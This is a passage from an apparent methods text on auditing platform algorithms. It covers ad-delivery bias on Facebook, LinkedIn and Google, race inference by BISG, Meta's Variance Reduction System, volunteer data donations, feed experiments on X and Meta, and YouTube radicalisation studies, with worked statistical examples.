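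The researchers had told both platforms to look for people likely to apply, so Facebook could say it had followed the advertiser's wishes. They therefore repeated the Facebook trials, this time telling the platform to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine trials.

Men and women who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it. Women may prefer delivering groceries, and Facebook may predict this correctly. The paired design rules out qualification as an explanation but cannot distinguish a real preference from a stereotype. Imana and colleagues consider ruling out qualification enough, because they read the law as excusing differences in qualification but not differences in predicted clicks.

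The only significant result on LinkedIn was barely significant. It is weak evidence, because nine tests at the 5 per cent level produce at least one false positive 37 per cent of the time. The paper also contradicts itself about this trial. It calls the direction of the result unexpected, but says that the jeweller's ad reached more women, as the workforce figures would predict.

The other eight trials do not show that LinkedIn treats the sexes alike. LinkedIn did not report users' sex, so the researchers again inferred it from location. In one set of trials, LinkedIn gave no county for 31 to 44 per cent of views. In one of these trials, women made up 49 per cent of the classifiable views for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 12 points, which includes both equality and a considerable skew.

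Even this interval may be too narrow, because the researchers counted impressions (the number of times an ad appeared), and one person can account for several. Ali and colleagues avoided this clustering by counting the people reached.

### Divergent delivery

Advertisers often use a platform's split test, or A/B test, to find out which of two ads people respond to better. Although the test may look like a randomised experiment, the platform still chooses who sees each ad, so the two ads can reach different mixes of people. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) calls this divergent delivery.

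Suppose the association compares two ads for a careers fair. Among people looking for work, 4 per cent click on either ad, and among everyone else 1 per cent do. The platform shows ad A to an audience that is 80 per cent job-seekers and ad B to one that is 20 per cent job-seekers. The click rates are then

A: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

B: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%.

The association would conclude that ad A is twice as persuasive as the other, even though each kind of person responds equally to both. Comparing the ads separately among men and among women would not solve the problem, because the platform also uses traits it does not report to choose who sees each ad.

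This problem does not affect audits of delivery, which set out to measure the difference between the two audiences. It arises when an auditor uses clicks to draw conclusions about people, such as whether women are less interested in a job. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the objection is to presenting the tests' results as if the groups were balanced, not to the tests themselves.

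Marketing researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Does "Divergent Delivery" Compromise A/B Creative Tests?*, a summary from the Marketing Science Institute, argues that choosing campaign settings carefully can largely prevent it. The seven significant trials show that telling Facebook to reach as many people as possible was not enough to prevent it in 2021.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

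Few American states record race in their voter files. In the rest, auditors can estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates the probability that a person is of a given race from their surname and where they live. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) checked the method against the race recorded in North Carolina's voter file, assigning people a race whenever its probability exceeded 50 per cent. Of the people labelled Black, 47 per cent were white and 3 per cent belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14 per cent were Black.

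Such errors shrink the measured gap. Suppose a job ad reaches 8 per cent of Black users and 12 per cent of everyone else, while a neutral ad reaches 10 per cent of both. With correct labels and lists of equal size, Black users make up 40 per cent of the job ad's audience and 50 per cent of the neutral ad's, a gap of 10 points. Now take 10,000 people labelled Black and 10,000 labelled white, with the error rates above:

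| | Black | Not Black | People who see the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 5,000 | 5,000 | 400 + 600 = 1,000 |
| Labelled white | 1,400 | 8,600 | 112 + 1,032 = 1,144 |

People labelled Black now appear to make up 1,000 of 2,144 viewers, or 46.6 per cent. Their share for the neutral ad is still 50 per cent, so the gap has fallen to 3.4 points. In simulations with 10,000 people on the list, the audit missed real gaps when the ad reached Black users at a rate roughly 8 to 26 per cent below the neutral ad's.

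Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate the true counts from the reported ones. In the simulations, it recovered the gaps that the uncorrected audit had missed. But with these error rates, it more than doubles any small gap, including one due to chance. The researchers then apply the ordinary significance test as if the corrected counts were real observations, so the test understates the noise and is likely to produce too many false positives. An auditor can check this by running the same ad twice and applying the correction to both.

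The measured gap is certain to shrink only if the labelling errors are unrelated to how the platform delivers the ad. Suppose a platform favours certain neighbourhoods and ignores race. BISG also relies on neighbourhood, so its labels may correlate more strongly with ad delivery than people's actual race does, in which case the audit will exaggerate the gap. A 2022 study of Uber users by Aaron Rieke and colleagues found errors in both directions, although the inferred labels could still help to show which group was worse off.

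Auditors can reduce the error by requiring a higher probability before they assign someone a race. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent lowered the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47 to 38 per cent. A higher threshold also excludes people whose names and addresses are weak evidence of their race, so the remaining sample may not be representative.

### Meta's correction system

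In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts bids while an ad is running, to bring the audience closer to the mix of people who were eligible to see it. For sex, the settlement measures the remaining difference as

½ × (|difference in women's share| + |difference in men's share|).

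If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience's recent ad views and 60 per cent of this ad's views, the difference is 10 percentage points. Because the measure counts views rather than people, showing the ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman in that audience would count as equal.

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads, none of them for housing, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. For race, the difference from the target exceeded 10 points in all 18 ads without the system and was below 10 in all 18 with it. The researchers did not know Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on, which made those ads likely to look close to it. The experiment shows that the system made the audiences of different ads more alike, but it is weaker evidence that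 those audiences matched the eligible population.

With the system on, ads reached 10 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 per cent more. Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have less effect. The audience for a hair-product ad was 60 to 65 per cent Black when the ad had no label, 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 43 to 44 per cent when it was labelled as a housing ad. This comparison is based on one ad, with three runs per label.

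At the time of the 2025 study, Meta still did not tell advertisers the race of the people their ads had reached, or how the system had changed their bids. The outside reviewer appointed under the settlement received figures by race and sex for housing ads, but received no information on costs and did not run test ads.

### Users of unknown sex

Google Ads reports sex as male, female or unknown. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that users marked unknown are more likely than others to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out can change the result. If 30 per cent of views come from unknown users and men account for 55 per cent of the rest, men's true share of all views could be anywhere from 38.5 to 68.5 per cent.

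Corpus and Koenecke studied Google search ads that a US state agency had bought to help people start businesses. In a campaign set to maximise clicks, 55 per cent of views with a gender label went to men. In a campaign set to maximise useful actions on the agency's website, with otherwise identical settings, 48.6 per cent did. This suggests that the advertiser's objective affects who sees an ad on Google too, though the researchers could not isolate the cause of the skew.

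They then gave men and women separate budgets of equal size and added the unlabelled users first to one group, then to the other. Men's share in the click campaign fell only from 55.0 to 54.7 per cent, with a 99 per cent interval of 53.3 to 56.1. Corpus and Koenecke count this as a reduction, but the data are equally compatible with no change. Keeping the equal budgets but leaving out the unlabelled users lowered the share to 52.2 per cent. Women cost more to reach in those campaigns, as in Lambrecht and Tucker's study, so equal budgets still bought more views by men.

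Buying ads in pairs is impractical for studying some subjects, such as the campaigns that political parties actually run. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) examines records of ads from such campaigns and acknowledges that they cannot support causal claims about algorithmic bias. It still concludes that delivery algorithms play a central role in who sees political ads, beyond what advertisers intend. This is a causal claim, and testing it would require ads whose content, budget and timing the auditor controls.

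## Data from real users: donations, browser extensions and field experiments

To find out what a platform shows its real users, an auditor needs their help, because simulated accounts have invented histories and an advertising tool provides data only on the auditor's own advertisements. Volunteers usually install a browser extension, a small program that can read the web pages they visit and change what appears on them.

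Some browser extensions record what volunteers see while they use a platform as usual. Others run preset queries, so that every volunteer's browser sends the same request but with its own location and history. In a field experiment, the extension alters the volunteers' feeds at random so that researchers can measure how the change affects the volunteers. People can also donate existing records, such as the file a company holds on them, without installing anything. All these audits depend on volunteers, who may differ from other users in ways that affect the result.

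### Preset queries before an election

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised search results and feeds could enclose people in "filter bubbles" of news that matches their views. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*, tested how far Google's search could create such bubbles before the German federal election of September 2017. The project's partners and the news site Spiegel Online called for volunteers, who installed a browser extension 4,384 times. The extension searched Google for seven parties and nine leading politicians up to six times a day, if the browser was open, and sent the first page of results to the researchers.

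The analysis covers 27 days and about 500 volunteers a day. The researchers discarded 34 per cent of the donated links because the first version of the Firefox extension gave every user the same identification number, which made it impossible to tell who had sent which results. After cleaning, they had 315,197 lists of results from 1,759 users.

For each search, the researchers compared every pair of lists from the same moment and counted the links that both contained. They then calculated

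room for personalisation = average length of a list − average number of shared links.

Google's result lists had about nine links, not counting the news stories sometimes shown at the top. For politicians' names, at most about two links differed between users. For parties, three to four links usually differed, but Krafft and Zweig report that one to three of these were regional. For example, a user in Berlin saw the page of the Berlin Social Democrats, while a user in Munich saw that of the party's local branch.

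The formula gives an upper limit on personalisation, because lists also differ through chance and location. The researchers had no duplicate accounts to measure the noise floor. This hardly matters for their purpose, since subtracting the noise could only have lowered that limit.

However, an average can hide a minority of users who see very different results. Suppose 90 per cent of users see the same nine links and the other 10 per cent see nine completely different ones. Two users drawn at random belong to different groups 18 per cent of the time, so on average 9 × 0.18 = 1.6 links differ. This is within the range the researchers found for politicians, even though a tenth of the users share no links with the rest. In the real data, chance and location explain part of the difference, so any such minority would probably be smaller. An auditor can look for such a minority by reporting how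 similarity varies between pairs of users, as Krafft and colleagues did for the order of the results.

They also counted how often two users had different links in the same position. For party names in German-language lists, the links differed in 7 per cent of comparisons for first place and 87 per cent for tenth. The tenth-place figure can be this high even when the lists overlap heavily. If Google inserts one local page in third place in one user's list, the two lists still share nine of ten links, but every position from the third down differs. Someone who reported only the tenth-place figure could have concluded from the same data that Google shows almost everyone something different.

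### Who donated, and for which searches

The volunteers chose to take part, and many were presumably readers of Spiegel Online. If they had similar interests and politics, even a strongly personalised search engine might have shown them similar results. Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be representative but assume that a representative one would not change the main findings much. An auditor could check this by asking volunteers about their politics and testing whether search results differ more between people from opposing camps than between people from the same camp.

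The choice of queries also limits the conclusion. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018), an earlier report on the project, lists the websites that appeared most often. For six of the seven parties, the party's own site came first. Someone who searches for a party's name probably wants that site, whatever their politics, so the search leaves little room for personalisation. A search for "immigration" or "are vaccines safe" might leave more. The 2019 article goes too far when it concludes that Google had "switched off" one of the main pillars of the filter bubble theory, though Krafft and Zweig elsewhere limit the finding to the search terms and period they studied.

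The extension also affected Google's public search statistics, which showed a visible rise in searches for two of the less prominent politicians after the project began. The researchers expect that this had little influence on the ranking because the extension never clicked on a result, but they could not check. The extension also ran all its searches within about half an hour, whereas Hannák and colleagues had waited 11 minutes between searches to keep one from affecting the next.

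### Stem cell advertisements

In *Data Donations for Mapping Risk in Google Search of Health Queries*, Reber, Krafft and colleagues (2020) used a similar extension to check whether Google was keeping its promise to ban advertisements for unproven stem cell treatments from 1 October 2019. They recruited people with Parkinson's disease, multiple sclerosis or diabetes, their carers, and unaffected volunteers for comparison. The extension searched for phrases such as "stem cell treatment Parkinson's Disease", and automated browsers on rented servers in four countries ran the same searches as a baseline.

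The published analysis covers the Parkinson's group. In that group, 162 participants registered, including 24 of the automated browsers, but only 102 ever sent data. The researchers attribute this to the patients' age, since most people are over 60 when they are diagnosed, and present the study as an example of how hard it is to recruit people affected by a sensitive condition.

Even so, the sample showed that the ban had gaps. Between September 2019 and February 2020 the extension captured 21,188 advertisements, including some from private clinics offering unproven treatments. One banned advertisement in one volunteer's browser refutes a claim of complete enforcement, however typical or unusual that volunteer is.

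The data are much weaker evidence on whether the ban had any effect, because collection began on 30 September, only one day before the ban, and donations became regular only in mid-November. Reber and colleagues point out that the rate of stem cell advertisements did not fall during the study, but the rate could have stayed flat from 1 October onwards even if Google had removed half of these advertisements that day.

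Patients and carers received 0.76 advertisements per donation on average, unaffected volunteers 0.10 and the automated browsers 0.05. Reber and colleagues suggest that Google may have identified the patients as a target group. This is possible, but the groups were not randomized and may differ in other ways. Patients were most strongly represented in Britain, where a patients' charity supported the project, and advertisers may spend different amounts in different countries. Patients may also be older, and those who installed the extension may have searched for treatments more often than other patients. Comparing patients with unaffected people of the same age in the same country would remove some of these confounders. The advertisements that patients saw did not include a larger share of the most problematic kind.

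### Donated credit files

Volunteers can also donate records that a company already holds about them. In 2018, the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany launched OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that tried to examine the German credit scorer SCHUFA this way. SCHUFA rates how likely people are to pay their debts but keeps its formula secret. Volunteers used their legal right to a copy of their data and passed the files to the campaign.

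People who request their credit file and give it to campaigners are not a random sample. Some may do so because they have a bad score that they cannot explain, while others with unpaid debts may be too embarrassed. Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men have a score. Of those with a poor score, 5 per cent donate their file, and of the others 1 per cent do:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with a poor score | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
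| Donated files with a poor score | 50 | 100 |
| Donated files with a better score | 90 | 80 |
| Share of donated files with a poor score | 36% | 56% |

The donated files exaggerate how common poor scores are, and they double the gap between women and men from 10 percentage points to 20. But they give the correct odds ratio. The odds of a poor score (the number of people with one divided by the number without) are 2.25 times as high for men as for women in both the population and the donated files. This holds only if women and men with the same score are equally likely to donate. If men with poor scores are more willing to complain than women with poor scores, the odds ratio in the donated files will be wrong.

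Weighting the sample by age and sex, a common remedy, can correct for having too many young men among the donors, but not for young men with bad scores being more likely to donate than those with good ones.

Donated files can still support claims about individual cases. If a complete file shows a poor score and no unpaid debt, the scorer has given a poor score to at least one person with no unpaid debt. But it may be hard to tell whether a file is complete. An empty field for late payments can mean that the person always paid on time, that the company does not store this information or that it left the information out of the copy. An analyst who treats every empty field as a zero may wrongly conclude that the formula is arbitrary, when the missing data would explain the score. TikTok's records of simulated accounts similarly omitted most of the likes and follows.

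A credit file contains a score but doesn't show whether the person later failed to repay a loan, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate error rates as ProPublica did for COMPAS. To calculate them, the auditor would need volunteers to report back years later, and those who had gone bankrupt might be the least likely to do so.

### What users see and what they choose

Recording ordinary use avoids artificial queries, but the data then also reflect the user's own decisions. Suppose a job site shows an employer ten women and ten men, and the employer opens the profiles of two women and eight men. An auditor who has only the clicks would see that 80 per cent of the opened profiles were men's and might blame the ranking, although it showed both sexes equally. Clicks can also hide a bias. If the site shows four women and 16 men and the employer opens two profiles of each sex, the clicks look balanced.

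Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, therefore measured the two separately. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, their extension saved the pages of Google results that volunteers saw. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which websites they visited overall. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users had shared it, to 1, if only Republicans had. The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

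| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* are 0.026 apart on this scale, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart. So Google showed the two groups similar sources, and people then chose more partisan ones from what they saw. Anyone with only the browsing histories would have found a gap more than three times as large as the one in the search results and might have attributed it to Google.

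The small gap in what people saw may not come from personalisation, because Republicans and Democrats type different queries. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for the wording of the searches. This adjustment is right for an audit of whether Google treats two people with the same query differently, but in an audit of what news each camp finds through Google, it would remove part of the difference being measured.

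The researchers conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, lead people to partisan and unreliable news. The first two rows of the table support this for Google, though people tend to click on the top results. The third row is weaker evidence, because a visit to a news site may start from a link recommended by the algorithm of Facebook or another platform, and so may not reflect the user's own choice.

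The data also have limits. In 2018 the researchers deliberately recruited many strong partisans. In 2020 they used quotas for age, sex and race in their survey, but only some respondents agreed to install the extension. They collected data only from desktop computers. They also rated whole websites rather than individual articles, so two users who read opposing opinion columns in the same newspaper would look identical.

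A change in Google's records also made the 2018 and 2020 results harder to compare. In 2018 the researchers used Google's log of users' activity to see which results people followed. By 2020 Google had changed the log, so they had to write their own program to track the active browser tab. The share of participants who accounted for 90 per cent of visits from Google to unreliable news fell from 28 per cent in 2018 to 7 per cent in 2020. Such visits may have become concentrated among fewer people, but part of the change may come from the new tracking method.

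### Two feeds for the same user

On a social network there is no query, and users partly determine their feed by choosing whom to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of this choice from that of the algorithm. In February 2023, the study collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

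Tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political camp, by 0.24. Participants said the selected tweets made them feel worse about that camp. They liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This counts against the claim that the algorithm merely shows people the political content they want.

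Each user serves as their own comparison, so differences between users cannot explain the result. But the algorithm still influences the chronological feed, because users often follow accounts they found through the algorithm, and people who post may have learned to write posts that it promotes. Both effects would tend to make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's total effect.

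Milli and colleagues asked people for a reaction after every tweet but did not change anyone's feed. People scrolling through Twitter do not normally give such reactions, and a reaction to a single tweet may be gone an hour later. To find out whether a feed changes how people feel about their opponents, an auditor has to alter the feed and measure those feelings some time later.

### Altering feeds at random

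For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to study feeds on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before the 2024 American election. The extension intercepted each participant's feed before it appeared and sent it to a server, where a language model identified political posts with traits such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence. A post with at least four of eight such traits counted as hostile.

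The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other. All participants first used X with an unaltered feed for three days, and the treatment then lasted a week. The extension delayed the feed by about three seconds in every group, so the delay could not explain a difference between them.

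The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their controls (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each interval nearly includes zero, but two separate experiments with effects in the predicted directions are better evidence than either alone. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. That comparison describes only the size of the effects. Participants were asked only once, so the study doesn't show how long the effects last.

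The experiment measured how hostile posts affect people, not how X's algorithm does, because nobody received a feed without the algorithm. In the second experiment, the added posts came from other participants' feeds, and the researchers selected ones that matched the reader's own politics. Together with the Twitter study, the results suggest that an algorithm that promotes hostile posts makes people colder towards their opponents. But the two teams defined hostility differently, and the platform changed in the more than a year between their studies, so multiplying their results would not give a reliable estimate of the algorithm's effect.

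The researchers also report that the changes had no significant effect on how much people used X, and infer that a platform could probably demote hostile posts with little harm to its business. But in the second experiment, treated participants reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, about twice the control group's 0.52 per cent. Although this difference was not significant, only an equivalence test could rule out an effect large enough for a company to care about.

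### The experiment with Meta

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. According to Milli and colleagues, the team measured hostility between the parties from two weeks to three months after the experiment began and found no significant effect. The team published the results in 2023.

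This does not contradict the experiment on X. A chronological feed changes many things at once and may remove some hostile posts while adding others, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. The platforms, the years and the length of the treatment also differed. An auditor who works with the operator can change the feed itself, including on phones, and doesn't need anyone to install an extension. But the auditor also depends on the operator to keep the comparison stable.

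In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues, who were concerned with misinformation, objected that Meta had changed its ranking algorithm during the study. Suppose 6 per cent of the news in the usual ranked feed is unreliable, compared with 5 per cent in a chronological feed. If the operator adjusts the ranking for the weeks around an election and the ranked feed's share falls to 3 per cent, an experiment in those weeks would find that the ranked feed shows people less unreliable news than the chronological feed, although it normally shows them more.

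Random assignment does not prevent this, because the change affects everyone with a ranked feed at the same time. The comparison is still correct for the feed that Meta ran in those weeks, but it can't be assumed to hold for the feed that people had before or afterwards, which is a problem of external validity. This is a reason to doubt that the null result on hostility between the parties applies to Meta's ordinary algorithm, but it is not evidence that the ordinary algorithm affects hostility. An auditor can guard against the problem by checking the control group's feeds each week for sudden shifts in content.

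Neither experiment could show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. People who post write for the audience the algorithm gives them, and they have no reason to change their style when only a few thousand readers see a different feed.

### Drop-out

Piccardi and colleagues recruited through two survey companies and report how many people remained at each stage:

| | Bovitz | CloudResearch |
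|---|---|---|
| Began the screening | 4,293 | 1,333 |
| Installed the extension and opened X | 1,753 | 1,036 |
| Supplied enough posts | 1,688 | 998 |
| Had a feed with at least 5% political posts | 1,373 | 604 |
| Enrolled | 1,155 | 508 |
| Completed the study | 798 | 458 |

Only 22 per cent of those who began the screening completed the study. Most of the losses came before the researchers assigned participants to groups, often because people were on a phone or used an unsupported browser. These early losses reduce external validity, since the result applies to partisan Americans who use X on a computer and see some politics there, but they do not make the treated and control groups differ.

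Losses after assignment can, as with TikTok's bans on simulated accounts, even if both groups lose equally many people. Suppose each group has 600 members, of whom half rate the other party at 20 and half at 40, and the treatment has no effect. In the treated group, 100 of the warmer people find the feed unpleasant and quit. The control group also loses 100, but 50 of each kind. The averages among those who remain are

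treated: (300 × 20 + 200 × 40) / 500 = 28

control: (250 × 20 + 250 × 40) / 500 = 30.

The auditor would find a two-point effect where there is none, about as large as the real one on X. Comparing drop-out rates would not reveal the problem, because the rate is 17 per cent in both groups. The auditor also has to compare the earlier answers of those who stayed in each group. Piccardi and colleagues report that their groups were well balanced and that they found no evidence of selective drop-out.

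However, they excluded people who had loaded the feed fewer than ten times during the study. If a treatment makes some people open X less often, this rule removes them from one group only. The number of visits hardly differed between the groups, so the rule probably did little harm here. An auditor can avoid the risk by applying such a rule only to the days before the treatment starts.

### Consent

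Volunteers have to know what an extension collects, but telling them what the auditor hopes to find may influence their answers. Piccardi and colleagues gave participants only the essential information about the study's purpose and asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything. About 74 per cent had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Few participants, therefore, are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

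When the queries are preset, the auditor can tell volunteers more about the study, because they have little influence on the results. EuroStemCell, the public information project that supported the stem cell study, published examples of the searches and told volunteers that the extension would report whether they were logged in to Google, but not who they were. Volunteers could also see what the extension had recently sent. Such openness may help to recruit volunteers, particularly patients, who have more to lose if their data leak.

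A social media feed consists mostly of other people's posts, and a volunteer cannot consent on their behalf. Milli and colleagues collected only public tweets. This protects people who had restricted their accounts, but the recorded feed may lack posts from the volunteer's closest contacts.

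## When designs disagree: does YouTube steer people to extreme videos?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be among the strongest radicalising forces of the century. Critics feared that its recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, a path they call a "rabbit hole". Researchers have since studied the question with several of the designs described so far, and their answers seem to contradict each other. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared the recommendations with different things. Most of the recommendations they recorded date from 2019 or later, after YouTube had announced changes to promote fewer "borderline" videos, so the studies provide little evidence about the system critics first worried about.

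### Following links without a history

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, sorted 816 political channels into groups and recorded what YouTube recommended to an anonymous visitor who had watched nothing before. They estimated how often viewers of channel A saw a recommendation for channel B as

impressions from A to B = (A's recommendations for B / all of A's recommendations) × A's views × 10,

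assuming ten recommendations per view. Mainstream outlets gained the most from recommendations, while white nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost none. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube actively discourages viewers from visiting extremist content.

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, also collected recommendations without a viewing history. They compared the white supremacist "Alt-right" with two milder communities, the "Alt-lite" and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcasters. In a simulation, a program started at an Alt-lite channel and followed links at random for five steps. It came across an Alt-right channel in about 4 per cent of runs using recommended channels, but in only 0.05 per cent using recommended videos. Ribeiro and colleagues stressed that viewers can discover extreme channels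 through YouTube's recommendations.

These results hardly conflict. Both teams found that YouTube rarely recommended extreme videos to a visitor without a viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev asked how much traffic the recommendations send to extreme channels, while Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether a user could reach those channels by following recommendations. The path Ribeiro and colleagues found ran mainly through channel recommendations, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not examine.

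Ribeiro and colleagues also traced people through 72 million comments. Of those who commented on a few Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3 per cent had earlier commented only on Alt-lite channels. This is evidence that people moved, but comments don't show how their authors found the videos. The 23.3 per cent is also a share of the Alt-right commenters, who are the smaller group. If, for example, 1,000 people commented on Alt-right videos and 100,000 had commented on Alt-lite ones, the 233 who moved would be about 0.2 per cent of the Alt-lite commenters.

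McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, objects that Ledwich and Zaitsev's conclusion holds only for new viewers. Ledwich and Zaitsev had argued that YouTube was unlikely to use vastly different criteria for people with accounts. But YouTube's engineers have described how the system uses a person's viewing history, so a test without that history leaves out the input that matters most to the rabbit-hole theory. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) draws a more careful conclusion. It found that YouTube's default recommendations included fewer conspiracy videos over time, but warns that people who already watch such videos may still get many more.

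### Accounts trained on one side's videos

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues gave each of 100,000 simulated users a history of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from "very left" to "very right". The simulated users were not logged in and watched each video for 30 seconds. The researchers then recorded each user's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps.

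The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5 per cent of the very-right users and very left for 58.0 per cent of the very-left ones. Recommendations therefore adapted to a user's politics, but they were less slanted than the training videos. On a scale from 0 (the training makes no difference) to 1 (recommendations are as slanted as the training), the first video scored 0.58 and the first eight together scored 0.36.

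After 20 steps along the trail, very-right users saw 37 per cent more very-right videos than at the start, with no comparable rise for very-left users. The very-right videos became only slightly more extreme, from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

The researchers also counted recommendations of videos from 4,150 "problematic" channels. These rose from 1.2 per cent of all recommendations at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of users received at least one. The last figure is high mainly because each user received about 80 recommendations along the trail. If 1 per cent of recommendations were problematic and they were spread at random, more than half of the users would get at least one.

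"Problematic" is also a broad label. The researchers took most of their categories from Ribeiro and colleagues and from Ledwich and Zaitsev, and these range from white nationalists to socialists and religious conservatives. A recommendation for a channel like Ben Shapiro's, which Ledwich and Zaitsev list as religious conservative, is weak evidence of a path to extremism. On the other hand, the lists covered 38 per cent of the channels at the first step and 22 per cent at the last, so the figures for later steps are probably too low.

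In Iyer (2023), *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, Manoel Ribeiro praises the audit's quality and scale but points out that it used no real viewing histories and that people do not blindly follow recommendations. Few people watch 100 political videos in a row from one side.

### What real people watched

*Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube* used browsing records from a panel of real people. It found a small but growing audience for far-right videos and no evidence that recommendations had caused the growth. The records showed which videos people watched but not which ones YouTube had offered them.

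Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, filled this gap with a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in the second half of 2020. It saved the recommendations beside each video and showed whether the viewer subscribed to the channel. The researchers looked for visits to "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, and to extremist ones. They then defined a rabbit hole by adding one condition at a time:

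| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

A journalist could report either 0.01 or 7.3 per cent from this table as the size of the problem. The conditions on subscriptions make sense if a subscription shows that the viewer already wanted such videos. But if someone found a channel through a recommendation in 2018 and then subscribed, the definition misses that recommendation's effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may have become radicalised before the study, and treat their figures as a lower bound.

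About half of all visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example from links on other social networks. When people were watching an alternative channel, 48 per cent of the recommendations they saw were for alternative channels. These figures fit the findings that recommendations adapt to what a person watches but rarely start people watching alternative or extremist videos.

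Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an experiment that used volunteers' real histories but fixed their behaviour. In autumn 2020, 527 volunteers each started from a randomly assigned video and followed a rule, such as always clicking on the third recommendation, for 20 steps. Liberals and conservatives received slightly different videos, with a large overlap. Only 14 of the 527, or about 3 per cent, ended up in a rabbit hole, defined as recommendations in the most extreme 5 per cent and within a narrow range. The 3.0 per cent in the table measures something different, so this result does not replicate it. The volunteers here also had no choice about what to click.

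### Counterfactual bots

None of these designs compares what a person watches when following the recommendations with what the same person would otherwise have watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues built their experiment around this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023).

They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and selected 125 users, each with a sequence of 120 videos. Of these users, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right news in varying amounts. Only about 1 per cent of the histories belonged to far-right viewers, so a random sample would have contained too few of them.

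For each user, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. Then their paths split for another 60 videos:

- The control bot watched what the real user had watched next.
- The "up next" bot always took the top recommendation beside the video.
- Another bot picked at random from the top 30 recommendations beside the video.
- The last bot picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

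The researchers repeated this two or three times for most users, which gave 1,304 paths. They scored each video from left to right by its channel and defined the user's "preference" as

preference = average score of the user's path − average score of the recommended path.

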